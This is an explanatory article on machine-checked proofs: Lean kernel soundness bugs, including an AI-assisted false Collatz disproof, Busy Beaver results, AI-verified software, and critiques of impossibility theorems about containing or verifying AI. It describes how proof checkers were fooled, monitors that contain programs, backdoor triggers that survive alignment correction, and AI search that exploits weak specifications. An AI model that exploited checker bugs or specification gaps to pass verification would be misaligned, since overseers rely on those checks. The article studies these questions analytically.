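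*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented a second checker for Lean, written in Lean so that one can prove theorems about it. It can check all of Mathlib and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel, the small C++ program that determines whether each proof is accepted. By the paper's 2026 version, Carneiro had proved parts of the kernel correct and found one soundness bug in the process.

### The disproof of the Collatz conjecture

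On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with the help of AI, that the Collatz conjecture is false. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker by Chris Bailey, both accepted the proof, although it was wrong. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan extracted from it a short proof of "false", from which every statement follows, including the conjecture and its negation. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after he reported this.

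*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post by skybrian on the discussion site Tildes, reproduces at length a postmortem by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura. The bug concerned data types whose definitions use other types, such as a tree in which each node contains a list of trees. The kernel translates such a definition into a simpler one and checks the result. An argument of the inner type that played no part in that type's contents disappeared in translation, so the kernel never checked it, and it could be nonsense. Lean's usual front end would have caught this, but a program can send a definition straight to the kernel.

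Nanoda did check the argument, but its older version had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracted one component of a data structure, nanoda did not check that the structure was of the stated type. The proof contained a hidden expression that Lean's kernel never examined and the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before Lean's bug was reported. According to de Moura, Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

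De Moura calls the fault "an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's meta-theory". A missing check let the kernel accept a proof of a falsehood, which is a different problem from incompleteness, where some truths have no proof. Trying to prove that the code follows Lean's rules would have exposed the bug, and Löb's theorem does not rule out such a proof. Carneiro's checker had the same bug because its handling of these data types was translated from the official kernel.

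*Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post about the case, mentions soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants too. Lean's release notes of 22 July report that Patrick Hulin had used GPT-5.6 Sol to find an earlier soundness bug in Lean's kernel. That bug could not get past comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources, but the Collatz bug could, according to the notes of 28 July.

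Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that checkers written in different languages are unlikely to share a bug. The Collatz proof partly supports this, since it needed a different bug in each checker. But the release notes of 21 August describe another false proof that both the official kernel and nanoda accepted. OpenAI's internal models found a further bug, which came from the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal. The test is sound but incomplete, so it sometimes fails to recognise equal expressions. To save time, the kernel combined earlier answers, inferring that a equals c from "a equals b" and "b equals c". Its answer could therefore depend on the order of the comparisons, and a proof could exploit this to derive "false". Nanoda rejected both proofs that an OpenAI agent built on this bug.

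The Collatz exploit is now a standard test for Lean checkers. Of the 19 programs listed on Lean's public test page, 15 reject it, including the current versions of the official kernel, nanoda and Carneiro's checker. An old release of the official kernel accepts it.

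## AI-written proofs and verified programs (2016 to 2026)

Checking a proof in Lean is decidable, and Lean's checkers treat the proof the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote it. Finding a proof is still only semi-decidable. AI systems are far faster than a search through every text in order of length, because they try promising steps first. But when a statement has no proof, they can't always detect that and stop searching.

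In a consistent system that contains the axioms of Q, no algorithm can calculate, for every statement, a limit on how long its shortest proof would be if it had one. With such a limit, one could try every text up to that length and, if none was a proof, conclude that the statement has no proof. This would decide which statements are provable, which no algorithm can do for such a system. So if a person or an AI system calculates from each statement how long a proof to search for before giving up, some provable statement will have only longer proofs.

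### The longest run that ends

Bounding how long a program can run before it stops is just as hard. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó turned this problem into a game called the Busy Beaver. It uses Turing machines with n states and two symbols, 0 and 1, each started on a tape full of 0s. Some of these machines run forever. S(n), which many writers call BB(n), is the largest number of steps taken by any machine that stops.

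With two states, A and B, the winner starts in A and follows these rules:

- A, reading 0: write 1, move right, switch to B
- A, reading 1: write 1, move left, switch to B
- B, reading 0: write 1, move left, switch to A
- B, reading 1: write 1, move right, stop

S(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state, two-symbol Turing machine takes before stopping, among those that do stop when started on a blank tape. For example, S(2) = 6. Anyone who knows S(n) can find out whether an n-state machine ever stops from a blank tape by running it for S(n) steps. An algorithm that computed S(n) for every n would therefore solve the halting problem, so none exists. This does not rule out finding individual values, such as S(5).

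In 1963 even S(4) looked hopeless to Radó, but in 1983 Allen Brady published a proof that it is 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. The next year Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this to be the maximum. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof that it is, which an online collaboration completed in spring 2024 with the proof assistant Coq. Most of the contributors had no academic affiliation, and the Coq proof's main author is known only as mxdys.

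There are almost 17 trillion five-state machines, but many differ only in the names of their states or in rules they never use. Leaving out such duplicates reduced the number to 181,385,789. The collaboration wrote algorithms that each determine whether the machines in a large family halt. Almost all of these algorithms use abstract interpretation. They search for an invariant, here a set of configurations that contains the starting one and no halting one, and that no step leads out of. Finding such a set proves that the machine runs forever.

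These algorithms failed on 13 machines, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.4 × 10⁵¹ steps, so nobody could have found the pattern by running the machine step by step.

AI systems can now do much of this work. *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)* (Stérin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 proved 258 of the 260 lemmas in the Coq proof for four states, with no human help beyond the prompt. In July 2026 Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate the five-state proof into Lean, except for two of the 13 difficult machines. According to the July issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), the last of these was added on 25 July. In both cases people had already worked out what to prove.

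### Six states

S(6) is larger than a tower of twos whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. The main obstacle to finding it, more than its size, is that some six-state machines follow simple rules but nobody can prove whether they stop.

The best known is Antihydra. Its tape encodes two numbers, a and b, which start at 0 and 4. In each round:

- if b is even, a goes up by 2 and b becomes 3b/2 + 2
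- if b is odd and a is at least 1, a goes down by 1 and b becomes (3b + 3)/2
- if b is odd and a is 0, the machine stops

The first rounds give (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23) and (5, 36), and after eight rounds a is 10. The machine can stop only if, at some point, b has taken more than twice as many odd values as even ones. If each value were odd or even with equal chance, as in a coin toss, the chance of this from a = 10 would be about 1 in 200, and it would fall by 38% each time a rose by 1. So almost everyone expects Antihydra to run forever. But b follows a fixed rule, and nobody has proved that its values behave enough like coin tosses.

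Antihydra's rules resemble those of the Collatz problem. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) cites John Conway's 1972 proof that no algorithm can decide, for every system in a certain class of such rules, whether a given starting number ever leads to 1. Conway's proof doesn't imply that Antihydra's case is unprovable.

Dos Santos and colleagues built a system at Google DeepMind that looks for rules like these. It runs a machine, searches the tape for patterns, uses the language model Gemini to generate candidate rules, and proves in Lean that the machine follows them exactly. It found and proved such rules for eleven six-state machines that nobody had analysed in writing. Whether these machines stop is still open, but the question is now about arithmetic on a few numbers, which is much easier to study than a raw table of states.

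Other machines have been solved completely. The September issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) records that the list of unsolved six-state machines, counting equivalent machines once, shrank from 964 to 797 between 8 and 30 September, and cites the growing use of AI as a large factor.

### A machine that set theory cannot settle

For some larger machines, the usual axioms cannot settle whether the machine stops. These axioms, known as Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), are enough for almost all of mathematics. Suppose a program lists every proof in ZF and stops if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the program runs forever, but ZF cannot prove this, because doing so would prove its own consistency. ZF also cannot prove that the program stops, as long as what it proves about whole numbers is true.

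Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, were the first to write out a reasonably small Turing machine of this kind, with 7,910 states. To save states, it looks for a counterexample to a statement about graphs by the logician Harvey Friedman instead of going through proofs. If true, the statement would imply that ZF is consistent. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, Friedman never published a proof of the result that the machine relies on. Later machines search for a contradiction directly.

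Stefan O'Rear had a machine with 748 states within the month, and by August 2025 Andrew Wade had reached 432. The record fell four times in October 2026, to 335, 254, 230 and, on 21 October, 215 states. ChatGPT helped to find two of these machines, and AI systems helped to write the machine-checked proofs for the last three.

ZF therefore can't prove the value of S(215). If ZF proved that S(215) is some number N, it could also prove by calculation that the 215-state machine is still running after N steps. ZF would then have proved that the machine never stops, and therefore that ZF itself is consistent. The value of S(5) was proved in Coq, whose logic is stronger than ZF, but BusyBeaverWiki notes that the proof uses nothing that ZF lacks. So the first value that ZF can't prove lies between S(6) and S(215), inclusive. Scott Aaronson conjectures that it is no later than S(20).

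By finding smaller machines, AI has helped to prove that this limit starts at fewer states than people knew, but it has not enabled ZF to prove more. A stronger system can, such as ZF with the extra axiom "ZF is consistent", which immediately proves that the 215-state machine never stops. But someone has to decide to accept that axiom, and a search for proofs in ZF cannot provide a reason to do so.

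### The Riemann hypothesis as a program

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is also equivalent to the claim that a certain program never stops. It is usually stated in terms of the zeros of the zeta function, a function of complex numbers. Those zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread, which a program can test using whole numbers and fractions.

Let L(j) be the smallest positive number that 1, 2, …, j all divide, and let D(n) be the product L(1)·L(2)·…·L(n − 1), with D(1) = 1. In 1976 Martin Davis, Yuri Matiyasevich and Julia Robinson, who had all worked on Hilbert's tenth problem, published the result that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when every positive whole number n satisfies

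(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/D(n) − n²/2)² < 36n³.

For n = 5, D(5) is 1·2·6·12 = 144. The fractions add up to about 5.55, and subtracting 12.5 and squaring gives about 48, far below 4,500. The sum depends on primes because L(j) is built entirely from them. If primes are spread as evenly as the hypothesis implies, the natural logarithm of L(j) stays close to j, so the sum of the fractions stays close to n²/2.

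A program can check the inequality for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stop at the first failure. Yedidia and Aaronson turned this program into a Turing machine with 5,372 states. Matiyasevich, O'Rear and Aaronson soon produced a 744-state version, which Aaronson made public in *Three announcements* on 30 May 2016. Matiyasevich's *The Riemann Hypothesis in Computer Science* (2018) gives a version for a counter machine that needs 24 counters and 128 instructions. By October 2026, Google DeepMind had a 95-state Turing machine, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids*.

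Running any of these machines could only have refuted the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, every n satisfies the inequality, so the program never stops. The same is true of any machine that correctly tests an equivalent condition, whatever its size. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis, found with Claude and written in about 17 million lines of Lean. Before the proof, nobody could rule out that the 95-state machine was like the 215-state one, running forever with no proof of this in ZF.

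Something similar had happened once before. In 1965 James Randels described a machine with fewer than 400 states that would stop only if Fermat's Last Theorem were false. Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem in 1994 showed that the machine never stops.

The new proof is far too long for people to check line by line, so confidence in it depends on the checkers. Lean's developers and the Mathlib Initiative certified it the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the checkers as Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron, and others written in different programming languages. Con-leche and con-ron have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, those proofs must assume more than the logic being checked. Using several checkers also reduced the risk of another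 accident like July's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

A mistaken definition deep in the library could have made the 17 million lines prove something other than the Riemann hypothesis. But David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had already written a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement. People still had to judge whether the statement was right, but it is only a few lines long and uses standard definitions that many mathematicians can read.

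### Programs that come with proofs

An AI system that can prove theorems can also write programs and prove them correct. In September 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues tested language models on 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, a model had to write a program and prove that it met the specification. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

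Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust. In both, the author supplies the specification and the loop invariants, and an automatic solver tries to prove the remaining arithmetic and logic. In Lean, the author usually has to write more of the proof. The three sets of problems also differed, so the success rates, which are more than a year old, are not a clean comparison of the languages. On the easier task of completing the proof for an existing Dafny program, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in the year before Bursuc and colleagues published.

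A benchmark like this counts a program as correct if it meets the given specification, so a useless program can pass when the specification is too weak. Amitayush Thakur and colleagues designed a smaller benchmark, CLEVER, in 2025 to prevent this. For each of its 161 problems, the model receives a description in English and must write the specification itself. It must then prove that its specification is equivalent to one written by people, which it has not seen beforehand, before it writes and verifies the program. Models from early 2025 completed almost none of the problems from start to finish.

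A year later, AI systems were verifying software that people use. Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, reported in June that a general-purpose AI had translated zlib, a widely used data compression library, from C into Lean without human help. The translation passed the library's test suite. The AI also proved that compressing any data at any compression level and then decompressing it returns exactly the original, provided that the data is no larger than the limit given to the decompressor. The AI-written proofs about Signal's code followed in November.

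Several companies want to do this on a much larger scale. Metz reports in The New York Times that the start-ups &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, all plan to use Lean. They hope to verify in hours or days what takes experts years, partly because AI systems now find and exploit software flaws so quickly. Lean has also acquired tools for ordinary programs, such as Velvet, a verifier that Lean FRO dates to October 2025. Velvet suits programs that change variables step by step, which is how people write most software.

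This is consistent with the undecidability of program correctness, because a company chooses which programs to verify and can rewrite one whose proof is too difficult. Most programs in the undecidability proofs are ones nobody would want, such as a program that runs an arbitrary program before it sorts a list. The theorems do rule out a service that guarantees a correct verdict on every program a customer might send.

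### Writing down what was meant

Metz reports the practical difficulty that somebody has to write the specification before an AI can prove anything about the program. Even verified software may behave unexpectedly, because designers can't anticipate everything that happens once people use it.

The theorem about zlib shows what a specification can leave out. A compressor and decompressor that both just copied their input would satisfy it without compressing anything, because decompressing would always return the original data. The theorem also doesn't cover damaged files or files that another program compressed. The test suite can cover such cases, but only one example at a time.

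Specifications in mathematics can fail in the same way. In January 2026, members of the Lean Zulip (2026), a discussion forum for Lean users, examined a project that had tried to define in Lean what it means for a smooth solution to exist. The definition put no condition on the solution's domain, so it could be empty. Any claim about all the points of an empty domain is true, because there are no points to test. Some required values were also only defaults, which anyone could replace to suit the proof. Lean could therefore have accepted a valid proof about this definition that had nothing to do with the intended problem.

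Weak specifications become more dangerous as proof search improves. A programmer who writes a sorting program will usually make it output every number in the input, even if the specification doesn't require this. An AI system that looks for any program with an acceptable proof may return one that always outputs an empty list, since an empty list is sorted.

Undecidability causes none of this. Even a device that could decide whether any program meets any specification would correctly approve the program that returns an empty list, because that program meets the faulty specification. The user never wrote down what they wanted in a form that the device could compare with the program.

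Undecidability also applies to some questions about whether a specification is faulty. For instance, no algorithm can decide for every specification written in arithmetic whether it allows every output for every input, though it is often easy to prove that a particular one doesn't. People can also check that a specification accepts outputs they know to be right and rejects ones they know to be wrong. This would quickly expose the missing condition for sorting.

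For compression, it is less clear what to add. No program can meet the obvious condition, that the output must be shorter than the input, and also restore every file. There are 2ⁿ files of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so two different files would have to become the same compressed file. People want the files they actually use to become smaller most of the time, but nobody has an exact definition of those files.

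## Theorems said to rule out safe AI, and the replies (2021 to 2026)

Several papers argue that safe AI would be impossible even with an exact definition of "harm", which nobody has. They start from the halting problem, Rice's theorem or Gödel's theorems and conclude that nobody can contain, verify or trust a sufficiently advanced AI system. Most of the mathematics is standard, but going from the theorem to AI is usually the doubtful step.

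### Will this program harm humans?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) considers a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output. To contain R, a control program must prevent it from running on D if that would harm humans, and let it run otherwise. The control program therefore has to determine whether R would harm humans on input D.

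No algorithm can decide, for every program R and input D, whether running R on D will harm humans. Let HaltHarm be a program that takes a Turing machine T and an input I, runs T on I, and then carries out HarmHumans, some fixed action that harms people. Running T harms nobody, because T only calculates. HaltHarm therefore harms humans exactly when T halts on I, so an algorithm that could always predict harm would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

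To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that any superintelligent program can simulate a universal machine, that its inputs include everything such a machine can run, and that its language contains an operation like HarmHumans. They conclude that containment is incomputable.

These assumptions are too weak for that conclusion. Suppose R runs whatever program it receives, keeps the result in its own memory and does nothing else. R is universal, and its language may contain HarmHumans, but R never uses that operation and is harmless on every input. The question about R is undecidable only if R, like HaltHarm, causes harm on some inputs, depending on the outcome of the simulated program.

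*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* also argues from Gödel and Turing, and concludes that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. But a system can be unpredictable in some respects and still have provable properties. The seL4 kernel runs whatever programs its users install, and no algorithm can predict what all such programs will do. The proof about the kernel still holds, because it covers the kernel's response to every request those programs could make.

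A monitor can also contain HaltHarm easily, without predicting anything, by letting it run and interrupting it just before it executes HarmHumans. The monitor only has to act if T stops. This works because the proof labels the harmful action. In reality, the same bank transfer can be a salary payment or part of a fraud, and telling them apart is difficult for reasons that have little to do with halting.

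The definition of containment also excludes a controller that blocks everything it can't prove harmless, because it will sometimes stop a harmless program. Alfonseca and colleagues say that in practice we must accept a small but positive error rate. A cautious controller can limit its errors to blocking harmless programs, but it might block so many that the system becomes useless.

To illustrate the difficulty, they compare inspecting a superintelligence with inspecting five-state Turing machines. At the time, no one had proved whether about 40 of these machines halt. The online collaboration that determined S(5) has since settled every case, without a general algorithm for halting.

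### Programs built to be checkable

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University replied within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Programmers can write code that is easier to verify, and they could design an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs as subroutines.

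Alfonseca and colleagues had rejected this approach in advance. They argued that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for train scheduling. A superintelligence, they said, would use a Turing-complete language and take the state of the world as its input, because people would want it to work on problems such as epidemics and poverty.

Nobody knows how to write down what a program for reducing poverty should do, or how to structure such a program so that a proof is feasible. These are much bigger obstacles than the programming language or a large range of inputs. seL4 has been verified even though it is written mostly in C, and the proof for the braking car covers infinitely many speeds and distances.

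CSER is a little too optimistic about ordinary programs. It says that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. That may be so, but the Collatz program takes only a few lines, and nobody has been able to prove whether it always stops. CSER concedes that AI systems may be too complex to predict in practice. Its reply is also weaker for large neural networks, because engineers train them for performance and mostly don't choose a structure that would make proofs easy.

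### Systems that always halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, Scientific Reports, 2025) accepts that no algorithm can check every AI system, and proposes building only systems that always halt. In its model, an AI system turns an input i into an output o, and a program called the judge, J(i, o), returns "true" if the output is acceptable. The system is aligned if the judge accepts its output for every input. The paper argues that guaranteed halting makes alignment and other properties decidable.

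No algorithm can decide alignment in general, even for programs that always stop. If the judge accepts only the output 1, a program is aligned exactly when it returns 1 on every input, and no algorithm can decide which programs do that, even among those that always stop.

Their argument does work if every input has the same length. With L bits, one can run the system on all 2^L inputs and ask the judge about each output. Each run ends because the system is guaranteed to halt, and the number of runs is finite because the length is fixed. At 1,000 bits, enough for 125 letters in a common encoding, the number of inputs already has 302 digits.

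They also suggest a fixed limit on the total number of steps, which has the same effect. A program can read at most N symbols of its input in N steps, so only finitely many cases matter, provided that the judge has such a limit too. They give 2^80 steps as an example of a tractable limit. A million processors, each doing a billion steps a second, would need 38 years to do that many.

They also suggest replacing every output that the judge rejects with a fallback output that it accepts. The resulting system is aligned by construction, so nobody has to verify the original one. The original system doesn't even have to halt, because a system that runs forever never releases a bad output. They acknowledge that this moves the difficulty to the judge. For an agent that takes many actions, the judge would also have to assess them together, since individually harmless actions can add up to harm.

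Melo and colleagues also propose to guarantee halting through rewards. The system would receive R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a penalty that grows with time until it exceeds every reward. Stopping is then the best choice for a system that maximises this quantity. But their paper starts from the question of whether a trained system pursues the objective its designers specified. A counter that cuts the run off after a fixed number of steps would stop the system whether or not it pursues that objective.

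Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects to their proposal with a 1950 theorem by the Soviet mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list exactly the first-order statements that are true in every finite structure, meaning every finite collection of objects with relations between them. For any Turing machine, one can write a first-order statement that describes a complete, finite run, and some finite structure satisfies it exactly when the machine halts. The statement's negation is therefore true in every finite structure exactly when the machine runs forever, so an algorithm that listed exactly these truths would solve the halting problem.

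Gumbau Mezquita reads "every finite structure" as "every possible finite hardware configuration", and infers that one can certify safety for a single computer but not for all of them. But the theorem applies only when there is no limit on the structures' size, and up to any given size there are only finitely many essentially different configurations to check. Even without a limit, the theorem rules out only a method that works for every statement. A proof by induction can still cover all sizes, just as induction proves that the first n odd numbers add up to n² for every n.

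### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita's other main theorem is about systems that rewrite themselves. An update rule turns each program into its next version, and the new version's behaviour depends only on what the old one computed. Under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it and its next version are either both safe or both unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property.

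Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that no algorithm can tell whether a program known to be safe will still be safe after the update. Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, and equates such systems with narrow AI.

Neither conclusion follows. The proof's hard cases involve telling a safe program from an unsafe one, and that question is already settled for a program we know to be safe. In the paper's example, "safe" means that the program stops on every input. The update keeps at most the result for input 0 and runs forever on all other inputs, so no updated program is safe. An algorithm that always predicts the loss of safety is therefore right about every safe program.

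A different update rule refutes the other conclusion. Suppose a program is safe if it returns an even number on every input. The updated program first runs the old one on input 0. If the result is 0, it returns 1. Otherwise it runs the old one on the given input and adds 2 to the result. This rule satisfies the theorem's conditions. If the first program always returns 2, the next always returns 4, the one after that 6, and so on. The program never stops changing, and it is easy to prove that it will always be safe.

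The paper also argues that a general AI could be adequately supervised only by an AI just as general, which would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. With proof-carrying code, however, the supervised system supplies the proof, and the supervisor can be a small fixed checker. Gumbau Mezquita discusses proof-carrying code but classes it with other forms of containment that each sacrifice generality, speed or exactness. The drawback of proof-carrying code is that the checker rejects safe changes that come without a proof.

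### A system that never errs, and that people trust

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. They define them as follows:

- A system is safe if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- It is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system also solves that problem with a probability above zero.

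The proof is easiest for a system A that always finishes and doesn't answer at random. A's task is to determine whether a given program always stops. Let G be a program that runs A on G's own code. If A outputs "always stops", G loops forever, and otherwise G stops at once. If A is safe, it can't output "always stops" for G, because that would be wrong, so G stops. Anyone who trusts A to be safe can conclude from this argument that G stops, but A can never output that answer.

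Their full proof also covers systems that use randomness or sometimes run forever. Here G takes a program p and a record of a run of A, and checks that A could have produced this run when asked about p. If the record ends with the answer "always stops", G runs p on the same input and returns something different from the result. Otherwise it returns 0. If A could ever answer "always stops" about G, there would be a record of that run, and on this record G would have to return something different from its own result.

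The same thing happens when time is limited. For any number N, there is a program that runs A on its own code and stops if A answers that it won't stop within N steps. If A gave this answer quickly, the program would stop in time and the answer would be wrong. A safe system therefore needs almost N steps to give this answer, while a person who trusts the system can see immediately that the program won't stop within N steps.

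The definition of safety concerns only false claims. A system that gives accurate instructions for making a nerve agent is safe in this sense, and so is one that answers "don't know" to everything. In the version that appeared at the FORC conference in 2026, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan replaced "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning", which describe the theorem better. That version also extends the theorem to judging whether a program ever enters certain harmful states.

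The definition of AGI is odder. On questions with two possible answers, a system that tosses a coin meets it, because it is right half the time on every question, yet a reliable person may not. Suppose a program loops forever if Alice, a mathematician, says that it always stops, and stops otherwise. If Alice never makes mistakes, she can't say that it always stops, but her colleague Bob, who trusts her, can say so and be right. Alice therefore fails the theorem's test for A, but this doesn't mean that she reasons less well than Bob.

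The person's solution depends on trusting A. The person proves that G stops if A is safe, then assumes that A is safe. If that assumption is false, the solution may be wrong. A may be able to prove the same conditional, and a second AI system that trusts A can answer the question about G as easily as a person can. The theorem therefore shows a difference between a system and anyone or anything else that trusts it, rather than between machines and people. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they aren't arguing for the superiority of human reasoning, and that a system like A could still solve "a vast number of interesting instances".

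They also weaken the requirement that the system never be wrong. It may decline to answer, or answer "halts" with a probability within 25 percentage points of the program's actual chance of halting. Even so, if the system always finishes, there is a program that provably halts with a probability of at least 99% but for which the system has to decline to answer.

### Hard in the worst case

In *The Alignment Trap* (2025), Yao considers alignment techniques that take a system's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and return a corrected one. One theorem is that for any list of such techniques, even an infinite one, there is a policy that none of them fully corrects. As stated, this can't be right if doing nothing counts as aligned, because the list could include a technique that replaces every policy with one that does nothing.

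Another of Yao's theorems avoids this objection because it covers only efficient correction techniques that preserve the system's capabilities. For each such technique, someone can construct a policy with a hidden trigger that survives the correction, and finding the trigger is as hard as breaking a cipher. This is a good reason not to rely on inspecting a system from an untrusted supplier, but it doesn't show that systems without such a trigger are hard to verify.

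Großmann's position paper *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026) collects many such results. In one, Ayushi Agarwal (2026) proved that deciding whether a system has a given alignment property on all inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks and undecidable for Turing-complete systems. Agarwal also showed that a finite number of observations can't generally certify such a property when the range of inputs is unlimited. Großmann concedes that worst-case results "do not imply that every restricted system or alignment property is hard to verify".

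Großmann nevertheless considers worst-case analysis appropriate, because a guarantee has to hold in rare and difficult cases as well as typical ones. That is true of the inputs to one system, but the theorems are about the worst case among all systems. The proof for the braking car has to cover every permitted speed and distance, but only for that car's controller, and engineers who can choose what to build can avoid the controllers that are hardest to verify.

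Großmann also makes an argument from scale that does not depend on undecidability. If a system makes a harmful mistake once in a million uses, a billion uses a day will produce about a thousand harmful mistakes a day. Much lower rates are hard to establish by testing. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion independent tests that resemble actual use, with no failures.

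### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed guaranteed safe AI in 2024, an approach meant to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees that go beyond test results. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. The proof may give an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

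Steve Omohundro, who with the physicist Max Tegmark argued for provably safe systems in 2023, answers the halting problem by saying that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design their systems to be verifiable. As with proof-carrying code, an untrusted AI could supply programs, chip designs or plans together with proofs for a trusted checker. AI systems have already produced proofs about some software, including zlib and Signal's code.

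Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that proofs are about symbols, and that the hard part for AI is modelling the physical world. NASA's engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but their proof covered faults in the software, not the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions.

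One of Tegmark and Omohundro's goals is a DNA synthesiser that provably can't produce dangerous pathogens. Dickson argues that predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the whole body, perhaps for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, specially simplified cell. The human body has roughly 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. A simulation would also need data about the body's initial state, and a map of a millionth of a human brain takes up 1.4 million gigabytes. Finally, the buyer of a synthesiser would have to know that their machine is the one the proof describes.

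One reply is that useful specifications can be much narrower. A specification that a synthesiser must refuse every sequence on a list of known pathogens doesn't require a model of the human body, because it concerns only the sequences and the machine. But it offers no protection against a pathogen that isn't on the list. Großmann describes a related case in which an AI system helps a drug company improve how a protein binds. The work is harmless until a new pathogen emerges that depends on a similar binding process.

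Omohundro replied to Dickson that physicists know the fundamental laws that govern everyday conditions, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models. Critics answered that engineers rarely derive those models from fundamental physics, and instead rely on measurements and leave generous safety margins. Someone who knew quantum theory but had never seen experiments on water could hardly predict the forms of ice that appear under high pressure.

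But a model can support a guarantee without being exact. The car's proof can allow for any braking strength within a range, and measurements can give good evidence that the real brakes stay within it. The approach is therefore most promising where engineers can find reliable limits of this kind. Nobody knows comparable limits for the effects of a new virus, or for what people will do after reading a chatbot's answer.

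Such limits are even harder to find when a system changes the thing it models. Großmann gives the example of software that sends more police to areas with more recorded crime. The extra officers record more crime there, so the software sends still more officers. This can happen even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go.

Omohundro has also described the more limited goal of protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI without proving that the AI itself is safe. This would mean, for example, software without security holes and hardware that doesn't leak secrets. Critics replied that a hostile AI could act outside the protected systems. They also pointed out that proving a program secure is much easier than proving it is no threat to others. One can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, but proving that it never triggers an unknown fault in someone else's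 database would require a model of that database and of everything else the program might reach.

None of these difficulties comes from undecidability. A device that solved the halting problem could compute many consequences of a model of the world, but it couldn't determine whether the model was accurate.

### The British programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on guaranteed safe AI since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind "gatekeepers" that verify what it does.

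In November 2025 the agency cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research shortly before applications closed. ARIA (2025) explained that AI models were improving so fast that it expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive without a dedicated team. The £18 million set aside for this work went to tools for modelling and verification instead.

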